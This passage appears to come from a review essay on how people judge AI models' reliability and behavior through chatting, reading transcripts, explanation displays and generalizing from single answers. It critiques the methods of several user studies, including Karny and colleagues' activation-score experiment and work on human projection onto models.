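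Varying how good the system is also helps, because when a model is better than people expect, good evidence and mere charm both raise their estimates of it. Jones and colleagues set up assistants that were right all of the time, half of the time or never. A researcher who uses both a strong and a weak model can check whether people's estimates for the two move apart after the chat or both rise.

The effect of talking is then a difference between two changes:

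Effect of talking = (after − before) for talkers − (after − before) for the comparison group

The numbers below are invented. Each person made twenty yes-or-no predictions, and the last column shows the change in how many they expected to get right.

| | Brier score before | Brier score after | Change | Change in expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the model | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.04 | +3 |
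| Read the transcripts | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.04 | +1 |
| No contact | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0 |

Half of the talkers' improvement comes from doing the task twice, because people with no contact improved by that amount. The other half comes from seeing the model's answers, because the readers improved as much as the talkers. Talking didn't improve accuracy more than reading did, but it raised confidence by two more questions. With only the first row, a researcher would have attributed the entire improvement to the conversation.

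### Ratings before and after ten minutes of chat

Karny and colleagues had 246 American adults rate a chatbot before and after talking to it. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024 whose internal activity researchers can record. Each participant had two sessions, and in each they read the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that give it its character. One session's prompt described an assistant that always obeys the user, and the other's described a bold, opinionated character willing to play any role.

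After reading the prompt, participants predicted how the chatbot would behave by rating it on six scales from −10 to +10. Each scale ran between two opposites. Three of the pairs were toxic and respectful, sycophantic and honest, and romantic and platonic. The other three scales covered empathy, sophistication and how robotic the chatbot seemed. Participants then chatted with it for ten minutes about whatever they liked. They were told to pay attention to its personality and work out how it behaves. Afterward, they rated it on the same six scales again.

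The researchers compared these ratings with scores that they computed from the model's internal activity. To get an empathy score, they had the model answer 40 questions under five pairs of opposite instructions, one telling it to be empathetic and the other telling it not to be. They averaged the internal activity behind the empathetic answers and subtracted the average behind the unempathetic ones. The result is a long list of numbers, v, that gives the direction in which the activity shifts when the model is being empathetic. During a chat, they recorded the activity just before each reply, a, and calculated how far it lay in that direction:

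Activation score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

If each list had only two numbers, with v = (2, 0) and a = (1, 3), the score would be 2/4 = 0.5, so the activity would lie half as far in the empathetic direction as v. The 3 doesn't affect the score because it lies in an unrelated direction. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using the most extreme values from simulated conversations, and put people's ratings on the same scale.

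In the first session, participants' average error for the assistant rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it. For the role-play character, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. An error of 0.6 equals six points on the scale participants used, so their ratings were often far from the scores even before the chat.

In the second session, everyone repeated the procedure with the other character, and all but 81 randomly chosen people also saw a display of the model's internal activity. By the end, those 81 people rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had before the study (p = .046, so chance alone would produce a change this large slightly less than 5 percent of the time). Their trust rose by 0.27 points. Karny and colleagues conclude that ordinary conversation made people more confident without making them more accurate.

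### How far to believe the rise in error

The rise in error may not mean that people's estimates got worse, because the figures of 0.63 and 0.71 compare what people thought after the chat with the chatbot's score before it, when the model had processed only the system prompt. If a participant notices that the chatbot has become colder and lowers her rating, she moves away from that starting score, so her measured error rises even though she noticed a real change.

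One participant, P146, did this in the second session. The chatbot's empathy score started at 0.08, fell to −0.65 after P146 asked about retirement savings, and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. P146 found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. Across all six traits, P146's error was 0.66 against the starting scores and 0.53 against the average over the whole conversation.

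Karny and colleagues also compared the later ratings with the average scores, which gave errors of 0.64 and 0.69, and with the final scores, which gave 0.70 and 0.73. All of these errors are higher than those from before the chat. But these comparisons still contrast a forecast of the starting score with a judgment of a different score, and a score that changes during a chat may be harder to estimate than one computed from a few sentences of instructions. A fairer test would compare both sets of ratings with the average score, but none of the paper's four comparisons uses the average score for the ratings made before the chat.

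The experiment also had no group that rated the chatbot twice without chatting. People may give more extreme ratings the second time. Suppose a trait's true score is 0.2 and a participant first rates it 0.5 and then, with the same opinion but less caution, 0.8. Her error doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, but not because of the chat. The researchers report no significance test for the rise in the first session, so chance may also explain it.

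Another problem is that participants' first rating predicted how the chatbot would behave, while their second, made after talking to it, described how it had behaved. The woman in the example has to predict answers she hasn't seen. A person could describe a past chat badly and still have learned to predict what the chatbot will do next, or the reverse. Asking participants to predict the chatbot's scores in a new conversation would have tested whether they had learned to predict its behavior.

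The activation score itself may also be inaccurate. Participant P224 asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. The replies read as supportive, and P224 called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. But the activation score for empathy was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the rating counted as a very large mistake in the experiment.

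Karny and colleagues used internal scores to catch cases where a model gives in to a user's opinion at the expense of the facts, which may not be obvious from its reply. But most users care about the replies. If a friend of P224 had read the transcript and agreed that the chatbot was kind, it would be odd to say that P224 had misjudged its behavior. The researchers didn't have independent judges rate the conversations, so we can't tell how many of the participants' errors were cases where the internal scores differed from how a reader would judge the replies.

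The scores for some traits also seem less reliable than others. Before the study, the researchers sent the model messages written to bring out each trait. Messages meant to bring out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to bring out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The assistant may not have become more sycophantic, or the score may not have measured the change. It is therefore hard to tell from this evidence whether people's ratings of sycophancy were accurate.

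A baseline for how well someone could do without trying would help, but the paper doesn't give one. If none of the six scores in a conversation went beyond 0.5 in either direction, a person who left every slider at zero would have an error of at most 0.5, which is lower than the average participant's. People's errors may also lean in one direction. In *Neural Transparency*, an earlier study by the same team, participants overestimated how much chatbots would show desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. Warm-sounding replies could strengthen that optimism, as they may have done for P224, but a measure that squares each error can't show this because squaring removes the error's direction.

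The larger errors for the role-play character need a different explanation from the paper's, which is that this character changes more during a conversation. In simulations, a single message shifted its scores by an average of 0.25, only slightly more than the assistant's 0.23. Change during a conversation also can't explain the errors people made before the chat, when they were predicting the starting scores. The role-play prompt may be harder to translate into six numbers.

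The rise in confidence has some of the same weaknesses. It covers two chats with two different characters, and people may feel more capable after filling in the same form four times, even if they don't talk to anything in between. Participants who saw a display showed no increase, but the paper reports no direct test of whether the groups' changes differed, and two rises of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the 5 percent significance threshold. However, there is similar evidence in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where 28 people's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they also saw a model's explanations, while the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

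In the first session, ten minutes of free chat did not bring people's ratings close to the model's internal scores, but this doesn't show that the chat made their estimates of the chatbot worse.

### Showing people the model's internal activity

The second session is better evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups that all did the same tasks the same number of times. Any benefit of practice would show up in every group. One group of 81 people had only the chat, while 85 people also saw a static display and 80 also saw a display that updated after every message.

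The static display was a ring-shaped diagram with a wedge for each trait, with longer wedges for higher activation scores. It showed the scores produced by the system prompt and never changed. The updating version redrew the ring throughout the conversation and added a chart of how a chosen trait had changed from turn to turn. After each message, it also highlighted the trait that had changed the most.

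People with either display made smaller errors than people without one. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations (p = .008) on the main measure, which compares people's final ratings with the average scores over the conversation. If errors follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of the people with a display did better than the average person without one. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the updating display than with the static one (p = .037), but this difference was not significant when the researchers compared the ratings with the starting or final scores instead. The displays mainly helped people who talked to the role-play character.

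With groups of 80 and 85, a true difference of 0.32 standard deviations would reach significance only slightly more than half the time, so the advantage of the updating display needs to be replicated. The size of the improvement in ordinary units is also unclear. The paper reports an average error of 0.33 for the two display groups, about half the error in the first session. If the control group did not improve, a drop that large would be a difference of far more than 0.36 standard deviations.

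A bigger concern is that the displays partly reveal the answers. People rated empathy while a diagram on the same screen showed the empathy score, and the researchers graded their ratings against that score. The effect was largest, at 0.49 standard deviations, for the predictions people made before the second chat, when the diagram showed the exact numbers they were predicting. Karny and colleagues treat that result mainly as a check that people could read the diagram.

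They argue that people could not just copy the display for their ratings after the chat, because those ratings covered the whole conversation. This is partly right. Participant P229 watched the percentages change with each question, noted which questions moved them the most, and lowered an empathy rating from 0.4 to −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46. That took attention and some mental averaging, but it did not require P229 to learn anything about the chatbot that would still be useful once the display was gone.

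The static display could also mislead. It showed the starting scores to people whose chatbot might since have changed, and participant P234, who used it to guide the ratings, called the chatbot mildly sycophantic after a conversation in which its score was strongly on the honest side in 10 of 13 turns. To find out whether displays teach people about a model, researchers could remove them and ask for predictions about a new conversation, with human judges rating the replies. (Whether displays are worth using at all depends on how they compare with other remedies.)

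### Talking compared with reading

That experiment had no group that read a transcript instead of chatting. Several other studies compare talking with reading, but in all of them the chatbot explains a separate prediction model, such as one that approves loans, and participants are tested on their understanding of that model, not of the chatbot.

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) used a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the model's predictions for a set of people. One group then got explanations by clicking on questions in a chat window, while the other got the same explanations in a written report. Both groups then guessed again for the original set. The groups started out about equal, but the group that clicked on questions guessed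 more accurately at the end (p = .004). Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

Here the information was the same, so the result favors choosing one's own questions. But the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. The researchers had planted a feature in the data that had no effect on the model, and they excluded, among others, people who used it to justify their final answers. Relying on that feature is a sign of not understanding the model, so if one format led more people to rely on it, the exclusions removed more of that group's weakest members and made the comparison unfair. The final test also used cases that people had seen before and that closely resembled those in the learning phase.

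*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 people who discussed an explanation with a chatbot to 20 who studied it alone for 15 minutes, about as long as the chats took. The explanations highlighted the parts of an image that had led a model to recognize, for example, a certain animal. Before and after the chat or solo study, participants saw explanations from three image-recognition models that had given identical answers and had to pick the model that would be most accurate on new images.

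The share of correct choices rose from 46 to 67 percent among people who talked to a chatbot trained for this purpose, from 46 to 54 percent among those who talked to an ordinary chatbot, and from 45 to 47 percent among those who studied alone. Trust in the explanations rose from 4.1 to 5.0 out of 7 with the specially trained chatbot and stayed at 4.1 among those who studied alone. This is the clearest case in which talking improved people's judgment of a model and raised their trust at the same time.

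The study does not cleanly compare talking with reading, however. The people who studied alone reread what they already had, while the others got answers to 358 questions, many of them about basic ideas such as what a deep learning model is. A written glossary might have helped them as much. Zhang and colleagues also picked images for which the more accurate models had the more sensible explanations, so anyone who understood the explanations could find the best model. In practice, explanations are often less helpful than that. The explanation that people discussed came from the most accurate of the three models, which may have made that model's style of explanation easier to recognize later. Each combination of group and explanation method had only five people.

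*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. For each one, they decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and could then change their decision. One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with tabs that showed, for example, which features had mattered most to the AI's recommendation and what change would reverse it. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation from a chatbot. The first chatbot used menus, the second used menus and also steered people towards the reasons they had given for their own decision, and the third used a language model and accepted free text.

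He and colleagues' tests don't support the claim in their abstract that the chat brought better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. They found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two chatbots with menus. Both the dashboard and those chatbots scored higher than no explanations on one trust subscale, which measured how understandable and predictable the AI seemed, but the chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard.

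People with the language-model chatbot scored significantly lower on an objective measure of understanding than everyone else who had explanations. The measure compared the three features that people said had influenced their decision with the features that most influenced the AI. This is a flaw, because someone who understood the AI's reasons perfectly but disagreed with them would get a low score.

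The effects on people's decisions were clearer. The table shows how long people took to decide and how often their final decision was right. The two middle columns cover cases where a person initially disagreed with the AI.

| | Average time | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 min | 35% | 57% | 62% |
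| Dashboard | 34 min | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with menus | 52 min | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot with menus and steering | 45 min | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chatbot | 62 min | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed with them. The language-model chatbot increased this overreliance the most, and significantly more than the dashboard did, even though people spent almost twice as long with it. The explanations may also have helped people accept good advice, but only the chatbot with menus was significantly better at this than no explanations. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who copied the AI every time would have been right 70 percent of the time.

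He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and that smoother conversation strengthened it. The results fit this account, but the researchers didn't measure people's understanding before they started or ask them for the probability that the AI was right. They also added the language-model group later, and it wasn't in their published plan for the study. The results show a change in reliance, which could have happened without any change in people's estimates of the AI's reliability.

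Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, also tried to give similar information to people who talked with an assistant and people who only read. They trained a model on too little data to predict bike rentals well, so that it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All 42 participants saw graphs of how each feature affected the predictions. The model did badly on half of their practice cases, and they got feedback after each case. One group could ask a language-model assistant about the graphs. The other had a written list of questions and answers, based on what people had asked in an earlier trial and on the topics the assistant covered.

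The final test used new cases, with no help available. The two groups did about equally well:

| | Chat assistant | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals (lower is better) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct |

Guessing would have given 20 percent on the questions about how the model works and 17 percent on those about its mistakes. Participants in both groups also predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.6. They may have learned where the model fails, or they may just have known that people cycle less in strong wind. Participants made only modest use of the assistance, and the study had no group without it, so it isn't clear that either kind of help made a difference.

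The data from Kruschel and colleagues don't support as much certainty as they express when they write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result. On the questions about how the model works, the results are compatible with the chat group doing anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to about 15 points better. With about 20 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is more than twice the effect of the displays in Karny and colleagues' experiment.

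The results of these studies are mixed on whether talking beats reading. Mindlin and colleagues gave both groups the same explanations and found an advantage for people who chose their own questions, though the study's exclusions leave some doubt about it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the people who chatted got information that the readers lacked. Kruschel and colleagues found no visible difference, but their sample was very small. It is also unclear how far these results apply to people judging the reliability of the general-purpose model they are chatting with. A chatbot that explains a loan model can look up which features affected a decision. Its fluency is no evidence about the loan model, although users may treat it as evidence. When the woman asks a chatbot about her rental deposit, the answer is a sample of the behavior she is trying to predict. She might therefore learn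 more from the conversation than the people in these experiments could, as long as she can tell whether the answer is right.

None of these experiments had people predict a chatbot's new answers before and after talking to it, with a comparison group that only read the transcripts. Such a study would need about 175 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between talking and reading.

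## How people infer a model's behavior from the answers they have seen

Suppose the model answered all four of the woman's questions correctly, and she knew it. A model that gets 53 percent of such questions wrong would still answer four in a row correctly about one time in twenty. She can't learn much from counting four answers, so her twenty estimates depend heavily on what she believed beforehand and on how she generalizes from those answers to questions she never asked.

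### What a run of correct answers can rule out

If a model has an error rate of e and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it answers n questions in a row correctly is (1 − e)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a run without errors leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

Highest remaining error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Correct answers in a row | Error rate still possible |
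|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the twenty answers is wrong, the limit rises from 14 to about 22 percent.

These limits aren't best guesses of the error rate. The woman may have good evidence, such as test results she has read, that the model's error rate is far below 14 percent, but then her confidence comes from that evidence and not from the chat.

A real conversation usually reveals less than the formula suggests. Five follow-up questions about one recipe aren't five independent tests. The limit also applies only to questions chosen in the same way, so she learns very little about the model's accuracy on tax law from three hundred correct answers about cooking. And if she notices only half of the errors, the error rate could still be 28 percent after twenty answers that look right to her. She will often miss errors in the subjects where she most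 needs help, because she knows too little to check the answers.

A user who knew where models tend to fail could learn how reliable a model is more quickly by asking about those things. But choosing those questions well requires a good sense of how success on one question relates to success on another.

### How much one answer reveals about the next

The four variants of each question in *Humanity's First Exam* differ only in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. A person who can answer one can normally answer the others. If models worked the same way, a model that failed one variant would tend to fail all four.

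Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency for models to succeed or fail on all the variants of a task together. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all four variants right on four tries each in 80.5 percent of the groups of variants, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if its failures on the four had been unrelated. For the 12 best models, between 61 and 85 percent of the groups with any failure had failures on just one variant, and the model solved the other three on all six runs. So a user can see a model succeed at a simple task and then get a wrong answer after changing a detail. She can also happen to try the one variant that the model fails and wrongly conclude that it can't do that kind of task at all.

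Asking the same question again may not help either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, about 70 percent of the groups of sixteen tries would have been entirely correct. The actual figure was 92.4 percent, because the model got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost everything else right every time. A user who repeats one of those few questions will mostly see the same mistake again and could take it for confirmation.

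Large differences between models are also hard to notice in a short chat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all sixteen tries had to be correct. Someone who asked each model one of these questions would get a correct answer from both about nine times in ten.

While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so these error rates are probably higher than those for everyday questions. The weak link between similar questions matters more for the woman than the error rates do, though the selection of questions may have affected that link too.

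### The human generalization function

People have to generalize from the answers they have seen because nobody can ask a model everything. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In their notation, b(x | f) is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f), which they call the human generalization function, is the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′. The difference between the two is what the person infers about x from the answer to x′.

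In one survey, people recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, both before and after seeing its answer to another question. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after pairs from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those as the survey went on. BERT predicted fairly well which pairs outside its training data would change estimates, with an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was correct. People's inferences thus depend on what the two questions are about, and different people make similar inferences.

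People appear more likely to change their estimate of a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. The difficulty of the question also matters. A wrong answer to a basic question about color may change people's view of whether the model can handle complex chemistry, but a correct answer is unlikely to.

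These inferences can be wrong even when two questions are nearly identical. In one example, Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out which position Claire ended up in after players on a soccer team traded positions. People who saw this answer thought the model was more likely to solve a similar puzzle about Alice, but it got that one wrong.

Such failures can make a more capable model less accurate in use, as Vafa and colleagues explain with a hypothetical example. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both may correctly infer that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly infer that the second is good at all mathematics. If she then asks the second model ten questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 20 of 30 right, while the first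 model, which she asks only the ten arithmetic questions, gets all ten right.

The second model's accuracy is lower, but it gives her ten more correct answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models leave her equally well off. If it does more harm, she is better off with the first, weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues tested for this with a score that can give wrong answers extra weight. Here y is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief after seeing the other answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers:

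Score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

A user with weight α would rely on the model only when her belief reached α / (1 + α), which is 50 percent when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 99. The researchers averaged the score over 500 pairs of questions for each of eight models and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. At the 99 percent threshold, it had the lowest, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest, 0.392.

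The reversal in the table is small. When wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score is close to the average doubt people have about questions the model gets wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would give GPT-4 a little over a 60 percent chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca almost the same chance on the questions it got wrong. At the 90 percent threshold, GPT-4 still came first. The beliefs in this test were also BERT's estimates, so no participant judged GPT-4 or Alpaca by name.

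All eight models are now several generations old, so their ranking is out of date, but the mechanism may still apply. A better model gives more correct answers, and each one raises people's expectations for questions that seem related, some of which the model will get wrong. How much harm this does today depends on whether current models still fail where people don't expect it, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. The survey covered only inferences from a single answer, so it doesn't show how people combine the dozens of answers in a long chat.

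### Expecting a model to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that some of these errors occur because people judge an AI system as they would a student. People assume that the system has a certain level of ability and that problems that are hard for people are also hard for it.

Considering the difficulty of the problems a student gets right or wrong is a good way to judge the student's ability. Suppose a good student solves 98 percent of easy problems and 70 percent of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80 and 20 percent. The weak student is ten times as likely as the good one to fail an easy problem (20 percent against 2), but less than three times as likely to fail a hard one (80 against 30). A wrong answer to an easy problem is therefore stronger evidence that a student is weak, and a correct answer to a hard problem is stronger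 evidence that a student is good. But if a machine fails just as often on easy problems as on hard ones, a failure on an easy problem is no worse a sign than a failure on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the mistake with a formula in which λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection):

Perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Researchers gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of online participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82 percent of the problems and failed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty for people.

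In the experiment, 911 people tried to solve ten of these problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their average estimate was 80 percent, which is almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90 percent on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, although its true success rate barely changed. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply, from 85 percent on the easiest problems to 30 percent on the hardest.

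The participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving another hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. They raised the estimate more after a success on a hard problem than after a success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points according to the fitted slopes. They lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, by about 5 points.

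The design may have encouraged projection, because participants had just tried to solve the problems, knew how hard they had found them, and had little else to go on. Their assumption that the machine would struggle where people struggle was wrong for this version of ChatGPT on these problems, neither of which is recent. It was still a reasonable assumption to make about an unfamiliar machine, and it will be right for some machines and subjects.

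Newer evidence from Kelly and colleagues suggests that people and models still find different kinds of questions difficult. Across 19 types of question, people's accuracy was negatively correlated with the models' accuracy (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Because the two groups answered partly different questions, only the order of the types can be compared. Someone who assumed these models would struggle with the same types as people would have got that order roughly backwards.

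Projection can also persist after people see a good deal of evidence. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people 60 problems, half of them easy and half hard, and let them assign each one to a human or an AI system. The humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. After each choice, participants learned whether the human or AI they had chosen solved the problem. At the end, they chose who should handle ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI.

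When the researchers presented the AI as a humanlike assistant called Morgan, 34 percent of participants gave it everything, and 55 percent found the best plan. When they presented it as a "black box", 15 percent gave it everything and 73 percent found the best plan. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and participants saw results only for whichever solver they picked, so someone who rarely tried the AI on easy problems learned little about how it did there. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to find the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that those people had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so in the later sample they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school". (Whether a friendly manner raises people's estimates is a separate matter.)

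### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Users might more easily forgive a wrong answer that a person could have given than a bizarre one. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, a reply about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misread the question that way. A reply about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

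The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, users asked the same thing and got answers that other parents rated equally useless, but the parents thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one mistake than the other. Then 905 people, nearly all of them parents or expecting a child, read three conversations in which Dewey had been helpful and two in which it had failed. Half saw the understandable mistakes and half saw the strange ones. None of them chatted with Dewey themselves.

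After the two failures, people's estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80 percent more if the mistakes were strange, and their trust fell 75 percent more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the strange mistakes, 39 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15) used it. Because so few people used it, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

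According to an episode of the podcast Colloquy, Dewey's answers were helpful 95 percent of the time. If so, the bigger drop in estimates probably left people further from the truth. But a reader who sees two failures in five conversations, and doesn't know that the researchers chose them, has good reason to lower her estimate, whatever the failures look like. A strange mistake may also be informative. It shows that Dewey doesn't understand questions as a person does, so a parent may sensibly worry about what else it could misread. The experiment shows that people draw different conclusions from equally useless answers, but we can't tell how much of that difference is a mistake without data on whether chatbots that make stranger errors also make more errors.

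### Expecting a model to choose as people do

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied how people predict a model's choices when there is no right answer, such as how much money to risk or give away. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine such choices for real money. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on average when deciding for a human user. They could read the exact instructions the model received, and they earned ten cents for each prediction within 10 percent of its average choice.

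The researchers separate two kinds of projection. People may expect the model to choose as people in general do, and they may expect it to choose as they themselves do. Rearranged slightly, their formula is:

Prediction = average human choice + r × (model's choice − average human choice) + ρ × (own choice − average human choice)

Someone who predicts perfectly has r = 1 and ρ = 0. An r below 1 means that the predictor underestimates how far the model differs from people. A ρ above 0 means that she also pulls her prediction towards her own choice.

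The estimates of r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and those of ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. In one task, participants had 100 tokens and decided how many to give to a stranger. On average they gave 27 and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49. With the estimates for that task (r = 0.20 and ρ = 0.35), a person who gave away 50 tokens would predict that GPT-4o gives about 40, and a person who kept everything would predict about 22. The generous person's prediction is closer only because GPT-4o was also generous.

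The way He, Shorrer and Xia calculate r is flawed because it uses distances but ignores direction. In one of the gambling tasks, people bet 32 tokens on average and GPT-4o bet 12. Participants predicted that the model would bet 36, so they expected it to bet more than people when it bet much less. The researchers report an r of 0.15 for this task, as if the predictions had moved slightly towards the truth. Applying their own formula to the averages gives about −0.22. In the other eight tasks, the average prediction did move in the right direction, though never far.

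A high ρ could arise simply because participants remembered their own answers and reused them as predictions. To test this, the researchers asked participants to predict how much of 200 tokens the model would give away in a task they had not done themselves. Those who had been more generous in similar tasks expected the model to be more generous. Their choices in the gambling tasks explained much less of the variation in their predictions. People therefore seem to project something like their general attitude to giving, and not just a number they remember.

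People have some reason to predict a model's choices from their own, because models learn from human writing and one person's choice is some evidence of what humans do. But participants gave their own choice a weight of around 0.4 in most tasks, which is high for evidence from one person. The model's average choice was also the same for all participants, so their own preferences could not help them predict it.

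In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted what other people would choose. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had when predicting the model. On average, the ρ for predictions about the model was 0.87 times the ρ for predictions about people. But the new group's predictions were much closer to the truth. In the task with 100 tokens, they expected others to give 24, and the actual figure was 20. Projection causes smaller errors when people predict other people, because the average human choice is then the right starting point. The two groups took part months apart and differed in age, so small differences between their results may not be meaningful.

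Experience with AI did not seem to help. People who used AI tools at least two days a week, or who paid for one, did not project significantly less or predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately. Those who had used text-based chatbots even projected slightly more than those who never had. However, the data don't exclude a benefit. They are compatible with regular users having a ρ up to 0.16 lower, which would be a large drop from 0.4. The researchers also compared people who already used AI with people who didn't, which can't show what use does to a given person. (The effect of long use needs studies of its own.)

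GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and r could be quite different for another one. When the researchers compared the same predictions with three other models' choices, a few were closer to the model's choices than to people's. He, Shorrer and Xia expect self-projection to last longer, because people with different preferences will keep making different predictions about the same model.

### How a better model can mislead people more

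He, Shorrer and Xia show with a theoretical model that people who make these errors can end up worse off when an AI model gets better at choosing what its users would want.

Suppose a man has to decide how much to give to a charity and has no time to research it. His usual donation is typically $10 away from what he would give if he knew the facts. An AI system that knows the facts would always give $21 too much. He notices only half of its bias (r = 0.5), so he expects it to be off by $10.50 and decides for himself. Then the developer improves the system so that it gives $19 too much. He now expects it to be off by $9.50, less than his own typical error, so he lets it decide. The improvement has therefore increased the error in his donations from about $10 to $19.

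Someone who saw the bias correctly would have used neither version, so the improvement wouldn't have affected him. The harm ends once the system's error falls below $10, because letting it decide is then the right choice. The lower r is, the wider the range of errors that cause harm. At r = 0.15, close to what the experiment found for most tasks, the man would let any system that was off by less than about $67 choose his donations.

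Self-projection can lead a user to delegate when she would do better deciding for herself, even if the system does exactly what suits the average person. Suppose a user with ρ = 0.4 has an ideal donation $15 away from the average. She expects the system to miss her ideal by only $9, so she lets it decide. It misses by $15, when her own guess would have missed by about $10. A user whose ideal is $20 from the average expects the system to miss by $12, so she decides for herself. She ends up better off than the first user despite her more unusual preferences, because she doesn't underestimate the system's error by enough to make her delegate.

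These results assume a hypothetical user who never learns from the outcomes. A real donor might notice after a few months that the system gives too much and go back to deciding for themselves. The participants in the experiment got no feedback and never had to decide whether to let GPT-4o choose for them, so it is still unknown how often people would make this mistake.

### From answering questions to acting

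None of these four studies tests whether people's impressions of a model from a chat carry over when the same model works as an agent, for example by tidying the folders on their computer. In the surveys and experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux, people judged answers to questions. In the study of GPT-4o, the model chose amounts of money on a user's behalf but did not act on its choices. Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools and left agents to future work.

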